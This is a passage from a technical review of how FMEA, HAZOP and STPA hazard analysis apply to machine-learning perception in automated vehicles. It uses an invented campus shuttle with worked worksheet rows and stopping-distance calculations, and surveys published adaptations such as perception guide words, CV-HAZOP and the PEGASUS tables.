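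The occurrence rating depends largely on the campus where the shuttle operates. Suppose that 10% of the shuttle's encounters with pedestrians happen in low sun, and that the detector then misses 32 people in 1,000, compared with 2 in 1,000 the rest of the time. The overall miss rate is 0.1 × 0.032 + 0.9 × 0.002 = 0.005, which matches the five misses per 1,000 in the tests. On a campus where 30% of encounters happen in low sun, the same detector would have a miss rate of 0.3 × 0.032 + 0.7 × 0.002 = 0.011, more than twice as high.

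A bearing's failure rate also depends on its surroundings, since heat and dust shorten its life. But that damage builds up in the bearing, where a technician can measure it, and the manufacturer can quote a failure rate for stated conditions. Low sun impairs the detector's performance without damaging it, and the detector performs normally again as soon as a cloud covers the sun.

Action priority does not solve this, because the team still has to enter an occurrence rating. With a severity of 10, both detector rows would probably stay near the top of the list, which is reasonable, but the team could not tell from the list how often the shuttle will miss someone. The supplement for monitoring and system response looks more promising because it covers what happens during operation, but it relies on the vehicle detecting that something has gone wrong. When the detector misses a person, the planner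 receives a list of pedestrians that looks normal but omits that person.

### Where the method does not fit

For the detector, the cause column is the hardest to fill in because there is no broken part at the start of the chain of events. In the hoist example, every cause is a defect or a loss of supply, and a repair removes it. MIT OpenCourseWare describes the underlying accident model as a chain of events in which defective bearings stop the motor, which stops the hoist, which leaves the load hanging.

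Analysts who apply FMEA to trained models tend to list circumstances as causes, rather than internal faults. In *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, Chambers (2025) analysed a small driverless vehicle that carries materials around a factory. One failure mode of its vision system is "contextual misinterpretation", caused by novel lighting and unusual object poses. It is rated 9 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 7 for detection, which gives an RPN of 315, the highest of the four entries. Most people would agree with that ranking. But the occurrence rating must depend on how often the factory has novel lighting, which the vision system's supplier cannot know.

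FMEA is not the only method that looks for malfunctions. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies the hazard analysis and risk assessment of ISO 26262 to five limitations of neural networks: poor generalization, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. Pavlitska and colleagues look for the malfunctioning behaviour that each could produce, although their survey of standards shows that ISO 26262 covers none of the five. The method fits explainability badly because the "hazard" listed, that nobody can validate or debug the model, gives analysts no vehicle behaviour to rate. Pavlitska and colleagues accept that this is not directly hazardous, though it makes other problems harder to find.

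Another difficulty is that an FMEA normally considers one failure at a time. SAE International's guidance for aircraft, which Carter, Chan and colleagues quote in Journal of System Safety's *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (2023), describes the method as typically a way to identify the effects of single failures. Misreadings often need several ingredients. The shuttle's detector might cope with low sun, with drops on the lens and with a person on crutches, and still miss a person on crutches in low sun through a wet lens. A team could give each combination its own row, but 20 conditions already make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A worksheet that took the software weaknesses behind the Tempe crash one by one could have rated each as tolerable. (Fault trees can combine causes, and some versions include environmental conditions.)

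The same output can also be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. If the shuttle's detector misses a pedestrian for a tenth of a second at 40 m, nothing happens, because the shuttle needs only about 11.5 m to stop. If it does so at 12 m, the shuttle travels 0.7 m before the detector picks up the pedestrian again, and the remaining 11.3 m is slightly too little. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a perception component is safe, therefore puts the limit on the probability that the vehicle crashes because of a misperception, assuming that everything else works as designed. By this measure, a detector with many harmless errors can be safer than one with a few dangerous ones.

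### Is wrong output the only failure mode?

Salay and colleagues saw much less of a problem when they asked in 2017 whether learning components have faults and failures that ordinary software does not. Some of the faults in the literature are conventional. For example, if a neuron randomly changes its connections during operation, the fault is in the software that runs the network. Others are specific to machine learning, such as a fault in the network's structure, the learning algorithm or the training set. But such a fault can only raise the component's error rate, so they concluded that there is only one type of failure, an incorrect output for some input. Since most failures of ordinary software also take this form, the existing recommendations for failure analysis in ISO 26262 apply.

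Omitting a person from the planner's list has the same effect whether the cause is a trained network, a programmer's mistake or a dead pixel. An FMEA team can therefore trace the effects of a learning component's wrong output through the planner and the brakes in the usual way, without understanding the inside of the network. This is useful at the concept phase, when there may be no network to examine.

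A single failure mode is too coarse, though. "Wrong output" for the shuttle covers a missed person, a person who is not there, a person in the wrong place and a person who appears too late, and these lead to different accidents. Splitting the row easily fixes this. The argument is weaker on causes, because it covers faults that raise the error rate but not the errors that remain when there are no faults. Conventional failure analysis does little to predict when those remaining errors will happen, which is most of what the team wants to know about a detector.

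Failure mode and effects analysis can also miss accidents to which a correct output contributes. Suppose the shuttle's detector correctly reports a person standing on the kerb, half a metre outside the shuttle's path. The planner drives on, and the person steps out. The detector made no error, so an analysis of wrong outputs would not find this accident.

### FMEA of the training process

When a model has no defect to find, analysts can apply FMEA to the process that produces it. Manufacturers already use a "process FMEA", which examines the steps of production instead of the parts of the product. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, adapted it for machine learning at Torc, a developer of self-driving trucks. They divide the work into eleven steps: requesting, collecting, ingesting, validating and preprocessing data; training, tuning, analysing, deploying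 and validating the model; and analysing feedback from use. For each step, a published template lists failure modes, their causes and good practices that could prevent them, with columns for severity, occurrence, detection and the RPN.

The entries are concrete enough to use as a checklist. If a request for data takes too long to fulfil, the season may change and the model will train on outdated pictures, so the request should state the time of year. If the request leaves something out, the training set will lack it too. The suggested remedy is to involve people who know the place where the system will operate, which for the shuttle would include the hospital's porters.

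Some of the pairings are looser. For instance, the template pairs incorrect data scaling with automated feature engineering, which does not obviously correct the scaling. Severity is also hard to rate from the process alone. Poor handling of missing values could be trivial or fatal depending on what the vehicle does with the result, so the team needs to know the vehicle-level hazards first.

Schmitt and colleagues illustrate the method with examples from automated driving and other industries, but they had not yet tried it on a complete project and left a proof of concept to future work. There is therefore no evidence yet on how many problems the method finds or whether the resulting models are safer. The best argument for the method is that technical guidance from ISO already recommends an FMEA of the training process without explaining how to do one.

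### FMEA of classifiers

Other researchers still analyze the product but rate its failures differently. *A Safety Analysis Method for Perceptual Components in Automated Driving* (Salay, Angus and Czarnecki, 2019) takes this approach and, according to Schmitt and colleagues, applies FMEA to a classification model in an automated-driving case study. Two of the three had argued in 2017 that existing failure analysis applies, but by 2019 they evidently thought classifiers would benefit from their own method.

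*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) applies FMEA to software that recognises traffic signs. Its worksheet has eight failure modes, including no output, late output and hardware failure, but the paper concentrates on one, the confusion of one sign with another. It gives every possible pair of signs its own severity. Reading a 30 km/h limit as 80 km/h has the highest severity, and mistaking a pedestrian crossing sign for a school crossing sign has the lowest. The paper drops the detection rating because the system acts on its images in real time.

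Each confusion has a severity score S (0, 1 or 10) and a probability P, estimated as the share of test images on which the model makes it. The total risk is the sum of S × P over all confusions, and the safety score is 1 / (1 + risk). The best single model, EfficientNetB0, made 17 severe and 27 minor errors on 6,315 images, so its risk is (17 × 10 + 27 × 1) / 6,315, or about 0.031, and its safety score is about 97%.

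Gao and colleagues then combined three models by adding up their confidence in each possible sign, giving more weight to the models with lower risk. This reduced severe errors from 17 to 11 and raised accuracy from 98.13% to 98.40%. Adding up the confidence without weights had already reduced severe errors to 14, so the FMEA accounts for half of the reduction, a difference of three images that could be due to chance.

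The experiment also shows how much the probabilities depend on the images. One type of attack, which made small, deliberate changes to the pixels, reduced EfficientNetB0's accuracy from 98.16% to 55.47% and increased severe errors from 16 to 118, although the model itself had not changed. An attack is an extreme case, but rain or low sun could also make a test set unrepresentative of what the vehicle will encounter.

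Rating each confusion separately improves on a single row for "wrong output", but it still gives each confusion a fixed severity regardless of traffic. In the severity table, mistaking a stop sign for a general danger sign is rated level 0, meaning no safety risk. That may be fair at an empty junction where the car slows down anyway, but at a busy one, a car that slows without stopping could drive into crossing traffic.

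### Hazard contribution modes

In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) directly address correct outputs that cause harm. A hazard contribution mode is a way in which a learning component's output can lead the system into a hazardous state, whether or not the component has failed. They separate three limits that an FMEA tends to merge: how close to the truth an output must be to count as accurate, what the requirements accept, and where the system becomes unsafe. An output can be accurate and meet the requirements but still make the system unsafe.

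They sort hazardous outputs by whether they are accurate and by whether the component performs as its developers expected from validation:

| | Accurate | With error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | The software locates a lane marking correctly, but roadworks have replaced that marking | The software judges the edge of the lane to be farther away than it is |
| Unexpected | A drone avoids a collision by banking left, a manoeuvre that worked in training, but the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right | The software misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

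In the shuttle example, the detector's output about the person on the kerb is accurate, so better pedestrian detection would not help. The remedy is to change what the detector must tell the planner, for example by having it report which way people are facing or moving.

Smith and colleagues see little intrinsic difference between the expected and unexpected modes, and separate them mainly because the remedies differ. Developers can address the expected modes in advance through data, training and tests, but have to rely more on monitors and backup functions during operation for the unexpected ones. This distinction is hard to apply at the concept phase, when there are no validation results to set expectations. The split between accurate and erroneous outputs is more useful then, because a team can go through the outputs in its architecture sketch and ask whether each one could lead to harm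 even if it were correct.

The modes are meant for use alongside FMEA, and Smith and colleagues describe the list as a guide to thinking, not as a complete set. They illustrate the modes with short examples like those in the table but have not tested them on a complete system, so it is unclear how many more hazards a team would find with them.

### Hazard analysis of data sets

Carter and colleagues, whose work the US Army funded with aircraft certification in mind, propose a separate "data FMEA" for the training data. The analyst goes through the features, sources and samples the data should contain, asks what would happen to the model if each were missing or wrong, and traces the effect to the hazards of the whole system. If the data set has gaps, the team can create synthetic data, add a requirement elsewhere in the system, or report the gap to the certification authority.

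The most useful part of the proposal is probably that the analysis comes before anyone chooses data sources, so the hazards determine which data the team collects first. For the shuttle, the hazard "does not brake for a pedestrian in its path" would lead the team to ask for pictures of hospital beds, wheelchairs and people on crutches before it bought another thousand hours of city street footage.

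Carter and colleagues took their example table from CV-HAZOP, an existing catalogue of 1,469 ways computer vision can go wrong, rather than analysing a system of their own. They would still have to add the effect on the model and, where data exist, the probability. The example suggests that an analyst could fill in such a table, but does not show how well it would work for a particular aircraft or vehicle. The method also depends on someone listing the right features, a weakness it shares with data requirements.

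### What FMEA is still needed for

A vehicle with a learning component still needs ordinary FMEA, because its lenses, cables, processors and power supplies break in the ways FMEA was invented to predict. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) applies the method to cameras, identifying how they fail, tracing causes and effects, and ranking the failures by probability and severity. Chambers left hardware faults out of the factory study to concentrate on those related to AI, so a complete analysis of that vehicle would also need a conventional FMEA.

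The same applies to the computer that runs the network. If a memory error alters some of the shuttle's trained weights, the detector may start to miss more people, which from outside would look just like a functional insufficiency. But this is a defect, and the engineers can guard against it by routinely checking that the stored weights have not changed. This check would not help with a detector that was never good at recognising people in low sun.

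Errors in data and labelling also suit FMEA. Suppose the people labelling the shuttle's training pictures marked some wheelchair users as vehicles because the instructions did not mention wheelchairs. The team can name the cause and correct the labels before retraining the detector. Even the occurrence rating has its usual meaning, because someone can recheck 1,000 labels and count the wrong ones.

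## HAZOP: guide words applied to what the system perceives and does

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team starts with what a system should do and looks for ways its behaviour could differ. The team applies short prompts, such as "no", "more" and "late", to each part of the intended behaviour and asks whether the result could hurt anyone. The chemical industry developed the method in the early 1970s for its plants, and engineers have since used it on nuclear power plants, railways and software. For a learning component, HAZOP has an important advantage over FMEA because a team can record "detects the pedestrian too late" without naming a defect that would explain it.

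### The procedure

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes four basic steps in a HAZOP. The organisers set the scope and bring together experts who know the system's design, operation and maintenance. The team then divides the system into elements, called nodes. Next, it combines each node's attributes with guide words to find deviations from the intended behaviour. Finally, it looks for each deviation's causes, the hazards it could create and possible remedies.

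Suppose a pipe carries coolant to a chemical reactor. The attribute is the flow, and the guide word "less" gives the deviation "less coolant flow". A half-closed valve could cause this, the reactor could overheat, and an alarm on the flow meter could warn the operators. The team records this in one row of a worksheet and moves on to "reverse", which prompts them to consider coolant flowing backwards. They might have missed that deviation if they had only been asked what could go wrong with the pipe.

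The classical guide words are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than", plus "early", "late", "before" and "after" for timing and order. "As well as" means something extra happens along with the intended behaviour, and "other than" means something else happens instead.

Software engineers shortened the list of guide words in the 1990s because data has no pressure or temperature. One result was Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), which *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) adapts to a medical robot. An analyst can use the same guide word, for a wrong value, to record either misinterpreted sensor data or excessive force by the arm.

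### Why HAZOP suits the concept phase

In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues chose HAZOP over FMEA and fault trees for a study of computer vision because it works even when analysts initially know little about the system. They also valued its guide words as a source of ideas. In *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2016), Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues rejected the classical FMEA because it needs a detailed design, which does not yet exist in the concept phase.

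A team can also carry out an FMEA on a list of functions, as Bagschik and colleagues acknowledge, so this contrast is slightly overstated. The bigger difference is probably what a team needs to know about causes. In the FMEA of the invented campus shuttle, the cause column for a missed pedestrian contained the entry "no defect to name". A HAZOP team can write "low sun behind the pedestrian" in that column and go on to the next row, because the basic procedure does not require the team to estimate how often the cause occurs.

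### The dependence on a stated intent

Qi and colleagues point out that HAZOP is based on the assumption that a problem can arise only from a deviation from the intended design. This is usually reasonable for a chemical plant, where engineers calculate safe flows and temperatures before they build anything, but less so for a machine that has to interpret its surroundings.

Sometimes nobody has stated the intent. The description leaves open what the shuttle should do about someone walking towards its path, so a team that applies "late" to the braking can't determine when braking would be late. Teams tend to discover such gaps during the session, because people disagree about what to write.

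A hazard in the intended behaviour itself is harder to notice. The shuttle "waits until the path is clear", so if visitors gather in front of it at the ambulance entrance, it will wait there as designed and block any ambulance behind it. The guide words produce departures from waiting, so analysts can miss the danger of waiting itself. Molloy and McDermid make the general point that failure-focused methods do not explicitly assess whether the intended functions are safe. Several adaptations of HAZOP reduce this problem by adding context to the worksheet.

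### Vehicle behaviour: the PEGASUS keyword tables

Kramer, Neurohr and colleagues developed one such adaptation in PEGASUS, a German research project on the safety of automated driving, and describe it in *Identification and Quantification of Hazardous Scenarios for Automated Driving* (2020). They applied it to the Highway-Chauffeur, a conceptual system that would drive on German motorways at up to 130 km/h. They looked mainly for performance limits and functional insufficiencies, and less for random hardware faults.

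Their first table covers the behaviour of the whole vehicle. The analysts choose basic scenarios that suit the ODD and combine them with basic manoeuvres, such as following, approaching, changing lanes or making a safe stop. They then apply 22 keywords to each combination. Five come from classical HAZOP, and others from work on driver assistance ("too many", "physically not possible") or from STPA ("stopped too soon"). The team added some, such as "outdated", while using the method. Analysts may use "wrong" only if no other keyword fits.

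A row for the invented shuttle could read as follows:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID | V-17 |
| Basic scenario | Pedestrian crosses ahead |
| Basic manoeuvre | Approach (includes braking) |
| Correct if | A pedestrian is in the path or about to enter it |
| Keyword | Too late |
| Incorrect vehicle behaviour | Shuttle starts to brake too late |
| Observable effect | Shuttle is still moving when it reaches the pedestrian's line of travel |
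| Further conditions needed | Pedestrian does not get out of the way |
| Potential top-level event | Shuttle hits the pedestrian |

The "correct if" column deals with part of the intent problem. Hard braking is correct when someone is in front of the shuttle but dangerous when the road ahead is empty and a cyclist is close behind, so the team has to say when a manoeuvre is correct before it can call one incorrect. To fill in the column for this row, the team also has to decide about people who are about to enter the path. The column does not help if nobody on the team thinks of the ambulance entrance.

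For the second table, the analysts apply the same keywords to the input, computation and output of each functional unit inside the system, such as the detector or the planner. They trace each deviation to its worst potential effect on the vehicle in every basic scenario. If the first table already contains the resulting behaviour, they note its ID; otherwise, they add a new row there. This cross-check is perhaps the method's best feature, because the people who analysed the vehicle level may have missed a behaviour that becomes obvious when someone examines the detector.

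The second table also records environmental conditions that could trigger the deviation, which later PEGASUS steps combine and quantify. In the last column, the team estimates whether a human driver would cope with the same conditions. Kramer and colleagues suggest that if a human would not cope, one can argue that the team has not found a new cause of risk. That argument needs care, because a driver who can hardly see through fog will usually slow down, and an automated vehicle might not.

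The first table is largely independent of the implementation, so developers of another system with the same ODD can reuse it. The trial on the Highway-Chauffeur suggests that engineers can use the method in practice. Kramer and colleagues left a comparison with STPA and the existing standards to future work, so it is unclear whether engineers would find more hazards with the tables than with other methods.

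### Scenes for a road-works vehicle

Bagschik and colleagues analysed a vehicle designed to protect road workers by driving itself behind a leading vehicle on the hard shoulder of a motorway, in public traffic and with no safety driver on board. They first drew a "skill graph", which shows what the vehicle must be able to do and how these abilities depend on each other. For example, selecting a relevant object depends on perceiving objects and the edges of the hard shoulder, because the vehicle needs both to judge whether an object is in its way.

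They then gave each type of skill its own keywords:

- Perception: no, nonexistent, erroneous, too large, too small
- Planning: not relevant, relevant object not considered, conflicting, physically not possible
- Action: absent, wrong, unattended, too large, too small

For instance, applying "physically not possible" to the turn rate in a planned path gives a path that the vehicle cannot follow. The keywords produced 37 malfunctions across 16 functions.

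A database then combined each malfunction with different scenes, which are snapshots of the road, the traffic, the weather, any object on the hard shoulder and the vehicle's state. In one event, the vehicle follows its leader at 10 km/h and does not take into account a relevant object, a person or an animal on the hard shoulder. The experts classed this event as hazardous.

The database also contains scenes in which nothing malfunctions but the vehicle is outside its specified conditions, for example in a lane that is too narrow. These scenes are closer to the accidents that ISO 21448 covers. However, the database records weather, road width and curvature only as "valid" or "invalid", so it cannot represent a misreading caused by low sun when the weather is valid.

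### Ten guide words for perception

Molloy and McDermid start from hazards that a vehicle-level analysis has already found, and look for their causes in what the system perceives. Their central concept is the hazardous internal system state, which arises when the system's model of its surroundings, or of itself, differs significantly from reality. Small differences don't count, because every such model lags slightly behind the world and has limited precision. If a pedestrian in front of the shuttle is missing from its world model, the shuttle is in a hazardous internal state even before it needs to brake.

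Analysts look for these states by applying ten guide words to the information that perception passes to the decision-making software. The examples use the invented shuttle.

| Guide word | Meaning for perception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No or not | Misses a relevant element | Does not report a patient on a bed |
| More | Reports several elements too many | Reports reflections in a glass wall as people |
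| Less | Reports several elements too few | Reports two people in a group of five |
| As well as | Reports an element that is not there | Reports a poster as a pedestrian |
| Part of | Fails to report an element that is there | Reports a porter but not the patient being pushed |
| Other than | Classifies an element wrongly | Takes a wheelchair user for a parked trolley |
| Reverse | Gives a value the wrong sign | Reports someone walking towards the shuttle as walking away |
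| Early | Reports an element sooner than safety requires | Brakes for someone far down the road |
| Late | Reports an element later than safety requires | Reports someone only when it is too late to stop |
| Intermittent | Reports an element in some images and not in others, or keeps changing its class | Loses a person on crutches in every third image |

Molloy and McDermid admit that several of these guide words overlap, and suggest experience may show that some can be merged. They kept "more" and "less" because a system can miscount objects of the same kind.

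"Intermittent" is not on the classical list of guide words. It was added because of malfunctions in real vehicles, including the changing labels in the Tempe crash. It could count as a special case of "no", but a team might then consider only people the detector never finds. Suppose the shuttle's planner brakes only after three matching detections in a row. If the detector misses someone in every third image, it finds them in two-thirds of the images, yet the planner never brakes.

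They also redefined "late", which is relative to the clock in classical HAZOP, to mean later than safe behaviour requires. If a visitor steps out from behind a parked ambulance 8 m ahead, the detector's report therefore counts as "late" even if it is instant. This partly avoids the dependence on intent, because the team compares the report with what would prevent an accident rather than with the detector's specification.

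A deviation is not always hazardous. Molloy and McDermid describe a Tesla that displayed a cloud formation as a crossing truck, and another that mistook the moon for an amber traffic light. They consider the false truck unlikely to be dangerous because it would disappear as the car moved on. The false traffic light could make the car slow down when drivers behind don't expect it. To judge whether a deviation is hazardous, analysts need to know how the car uses the information and what is happening around it.

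#### The lane-keeping tables

Molloy and McDermid tried their guide words on automated lane keeping. For the part that centres the car in its lane, they examined six parameters from the camera: the drivable area, the lane markings, the car's position in the lane, its orientation, the curvature of the current stretch of road and the curvature of the next one. With ten guide words, that makes 60 combinations, of which 26 appear in the tables. Each of the 26 has entries for motorways, other main roads and urban streets.

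The split by road type is useful because the same error can have different consequences on different roads. If the car recognises an extra area as drivable ("as well as"), it may end up on the hard shoulder of a motorway, but in a city it may enter a cycle lane or drive onto the pavement. If it perceives the next bend as less sharp than it is, it may enter the bend too fast, and on a two-way road it could then cross into oncoming traffic.

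The cause columns are less informative because all 26 rows list "incorrect interpretation of camera data", which gives an engineer little idea of when the misinterpretation will happen. None of the rows uses the guide words "early" or "late". There are also mistakes. For example, a related table for emergency braking lists braking too early as the result of overestimating the distance to the car ahead, when the result would be braking too late. Such mistakes are easy to make in long, repetitive tables, so a second person should check them.

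Molloy and McDermid answer the objection that competent designers would find such problems anyway by saying that these problems do reach vehicles on the road. They recommend using the method once a team has chosen its sensors and type of model, which may be later than the concept phase. But their example describes general functions without a specific implementation, so a rougher first pass at the concept phase seems feasible.

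### Three rows for the campus shuttle

For the invented shuttle, the parameter is the list of pedestrians that the detector sends to the planner.

| Guide word | Deviation | Shuttle's behaviour | Consequence | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Detector never reports a pedestrian in the path | Does not brake | Hits the pedestrian at up to 25 km/h | Patient on a bed; person bent under an umbrella; low sun |
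| Late | Detector first reports the pedestrian at 8 m | Brakes too late | Hits the pedestrian at about 16.5 km/h | Person steps out from behind an ambulance; poor contrast at dusk |
| As well as | Detector reports a pedestrian who is not there | Brakes on a clear road | Standing passengers fall; a cyclist runs into the back | Poster of a person; reflection in a glass door; drops on the lens |

The "late" row takes some arithmetic. Of the 11.5 m that the shuttle needs to stop from 25 km/h (6.94 m/s), it covers the first 3.47 m before the brakes act. If the detector first reports someone standing 8 m ahead, only 8 − 3.47 = 4.53 m remain for braking at 3 m/s². The speed at impact is therefore:

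√(6.94² − 2 × 3 × 4.53) ≈ 4.6 m/s, or about 16.5 km/h

The impact speed rises steeply once detection comes too late for the shuttle to stop. Detection at 11 m, half a metre short of the stopping distance, leads to an impact at about 6 km/h. At 10 m the impact speed is about 11 km/h, and at 5 m it is 22.5 km/h. Below about 3.5 m, the shuttle does not brake at all before the impact, so the guide words "late" and "no" have the same consequence.

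The row also gives the team a first requirement, that the detector must report anyone in the path by the time they are 11.5 m away. A better camera or better training might let the detector meet it when contrast is poor at dusk. No detector could meet it for someone who steps out 8 m ahead, so that cause needs a different remedy from the others in the same cell.

In the "as well as" row, the shuttle's own braking causes the harm. A cyclist following at the same speed who takes one second to react covers 6.9 m before starting to brake. If the cyclist then brakes as hard as the shuttle does, they will hit it if they were following more closely than that. Passengers who stand up during the ride, which the description lists as foreseeable misuse, could fall even if nobody is behind the shuttle.

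The recommendations for these rows conflict. Engineers could reduce misses by having the detector report people on weaker evidence, but the system would then normally brake for more posters and reflections. A HAZOP worksheet covers each row separately and has no column for this conflict, so someone has to compare the recommendations before anyone acts on them.

### Guide words for training and for the inside of the model

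Qi and colleagues extend HAZOP to cover how a learning component is developed. They illustrate their method, HILLS, with an underwater vehicle that must find and enter a dock on its own, using a trained object detector and sensors such as a camera. The analysis has three levels.

At the system level, the analysis is close to a conventional HAZOP. For example, if no data arrives from the camera, the vehicle may take no action and drift off course in the current. Possible remedies include adding an acoustic guidance system and keeping the vehicle farther from obstacles when it is uncertain.

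The next level covers the life cycle of the model, including data collection, labelling and deployment. A wrong label leads to low prediction accuracy. Qi and colleagues call this a latent hazard because it can harm someone only through the rest of the system. The lowest level covers the inside of the network. For example, unsuitable settings in a pooling layer, which condenses the image, may discard information the detector needs. Qi and colleagues also add guide words such as "incomplete" and, for data an attacker has altered, "perturbed".

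The life-cycle level seems the most useful addition at the concept phase, because a team can plan the labelling before it has a model, whereas the lowest level needs at least a proposed network. Qi and colleagues expect remedies to be easier at the higher levels. They allow a team to skip the lowest level if it has already found and mitigated all the hazards, though it is hard to see how a team would know that it had.

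The links between the levels are also weak. Qi and colleagues propose looking for a causal connection where the same guide word appears at two levels, as in "no action" by the vehicle and "no localisation" by the software. They concede that this works only if the analysts chose the same words. Some remedies also leave the difficult part undecided. For example, one is to keep the classifier's reliability for critical objects above a value X, but X is not specified.

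Chambers, who works in the science division of Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), makes a simpler proposal. HSE funded the work, but the proposal does not necessarily reflect its policy. Chambers added a HAZOP to the 2025 analysis of the driverless factory vehicle, with new guide words including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". In one row, the vehicle misinterprets a reflective floor as open space and could hit a worker. In another, it is too confident that it can clear an obstacle and attempts a risky manoeuvre.

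Words like these are easy for a factory engineer to understand, and "overconfidence" draws attention to the model's confidence scores, which the classical words might not. But some of them describe causes more than deviations. "Drift", for instance, means that performance gets worse as conditions change, and the team still has to work out whether the vehicle then stops too late, turns too far or does something else. Using these words after the classical ones is probably safer than replacing the classical ones. The worksheet is a short conceptual example, and Chambers does not compare it with an ordinary HAZOP of the same vehicle.

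### CV-HAZOP: guide words for the scene

Zendel and colleagues applied guide words to the world in front of the camera as well as to the system. They modeled the path of light from its source, through the air or another medium, to an object and into the camera, where it becomes data for an algorithm. They divided this path into seven locations with 52 parameters in total, such as the transparency of the medium. Applying 17 guide words to each parameter gave 884 combinations.

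Some of the results would be hard to think of without prompting. "Reverse" applied to a light source gives a source that casts shadow instead of light. "Spatial periodic", one of the added guide words, gives a light that projects a repeating pattern, which could confuse an algorithm that matches points between two images. The first version of the catalogue had 947 entries, because some combinations had several meanings. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine experts worked on it over the course of a year.

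Zendel and colleagues call these entries "visual hazards", but most of them, such as a flickering lamp, are potential triggering conditions in ISO 21448 terms. The catalogue covers computer vision in general, so it cannot show which of them would make a particular vehicle behave dangerously.

Unusually for a HAZOP, the results have some experimental support. The researchers marked areas of test images in which an entry from the catalogue was visible. They ran six algorithms that estimate distance from pairs of images, and compared the errors in the marked areas with those in randomly placed areas and in whole images. The algorithms made more errors in the marked areas, although for one the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that experts who use the catalogue can find difficult parts of an image. It does not show that the catalogue is complete, or that the same experts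 would have done worse without it. The algorithms were also conventional, and trained networks may have trouble with different things.

By 2023, the published catalogue had 1,470 entries (Zendel, 2023, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*). Zendel and colleagues had also used it to build WildDash, a set of road images chosen to contain known difficulties. Each image is linked to the difficulties it contains, so developers can measure how much a given difficulty, such as glare, reduces their software's performance.

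### Too many rows

Even a small system can produce an unmanageable worksheet. For the shuttle, the team might apply all ten perception guide words to just two parameters, the presence and the position of a pedestrian. Repeating this for five kinds of people (walkers, wheelchair users, people on crutches, cyclists and porters with beds), four combinations of light and weather, and two kinds of road would produce 2 × 10 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 800 rows. At five minutes each, the rows would take about 67 hours, and the team would probably stop thinking carefully before the end.

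Bagschik and colleagues' database produced 5,328 events for each of four operating modes, or 21,312 in all. Automatic filters reduced these to 1,462 relevant events, and experts judged 750 of those hazardous. Some filters removed only impossible events, such as failing to recognise an object in a scene that contains no object. Another removed every event in which the vehicle drove itself at 80 km/h, because its automated modes are limited to 10 km/h. Many of the remaining events led to the same hazard. Bagschik and colleagues suggest grouping equivalent scenes, but note that it is hard to prove that a grouping omits nothing.

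A team can also start with fewer prompts. Pandey and colleagues used only four for their depot vehicles ("loss of function", "more than intended", "less than intended" and "intermittent") and identified eight hazards. A list this short is quick to work through and may be enough for a first look at a vehicle. But it omits "late", so analysts would have to remember to consider late braking under one of the other prompts.

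Molloy and McDermid recommend choosing a suitable level of detail and noting when a guide word only repeats an earlier result. They also hope that manufacturers will share analyses of common functions and add rows only for what is new, as aircraft makers do with lists of known hazards. The Airbus A380, for example, has landing gear that can steer, which adds the hazard of touching down with the wheels at an angle. For a learning component, a shared list would work better for vehicle behaviour than for causes, because detectors trained on different data may make different errors.

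Language models may make it faster to draft HAZOP rows. *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) explores whether a language model can support the early stages of hazard identification, using a portable water production system as its case. Faster drafting would help a team that is short of ideas more than one that already has 800 rows and needs help judging them.

Some rows are worth keeping even though they describe impossible values. Molloy and McDermid keep the row that applies "reverse" to the distance a forward-facing radar reports to the car ahead. A correct reading is never negative, so the row leads to a requirement that the system detect and reject impossible values. They mention a medical device that caused two deaths, partly because it did not respond to such values.

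The riskiest filter allows only one failure per event. Bagschik and colleagues adopted it to conform with ISO 26262, and counted leaving the specified operating conditions as a failure. If the vehicle fails to detect a person in weather outside its limits, that counts as two failures, and the database discards the event. For a learning component, the weather may be why the detection failed, so the team should treat the combination as one event and keep the row.

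## STPA: analysing unsafe control decisions

In a system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a team starts from the accidents it wants to prevent and works back to the decisions that could lead to them. The decision-maker, called a controller, can be a computer, a driver or an organisation. A decision that is right in one situation can be dangerous in another, even when the controller does what its designers specified. For example, the hypothetical campus shuttle blocks an ambulance by waiting as designed, a hazard that HAZOP guide words tend to miss.

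### Accidents as a problem of control

Engineers usually handle complexity by dividing a system into parts, studying each part and combining the results. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in *STPA Handbook* that most older hazard analysis methods depend on this approach. It works for weight because the weights of the parts add up to the weight of the whole. It works for other properties only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, and do not affect each other through feedback loops. These conditions often do not hold for safety.

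One of their examples comes from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Every device worked as intended, but cars on a moving ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled them and they could not leave the ferries until tow trucks arrived.

Leveson and Thomas call safety an emergent property because it arises from how the parts of a system interact. A controller therefore has to keep those interactions within limits. If every airline chose its own routes and times, aircraft with no faults would come too close to each other, so air traffic control enforces a minimum distance. STPA is based on the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), in which accidents happen when nothing adequately enforces such limits. The reason may be a broken part, but it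 may also be bad requirements, misunderstandings or weak supervision.

"Control" here includes interlocks, maintenance, company procedures and government regulation. The model therefore suits the Tempe crash, to which weak supervision and regulation contributed along with the software.

### The process model

A controller can act only on the information it has. Thomas (2024) divides a basic control loop into a controller and the process it controls. The controller sends control actions to the process and receives feedback from it. The controller contains a process model, which holds its beliefs about the process and the surroundings, and a control algorithm, which chooses an action from those beliefs. The process model is a mental picture of the situation if the controller is a person, and stored data if it is a computer.

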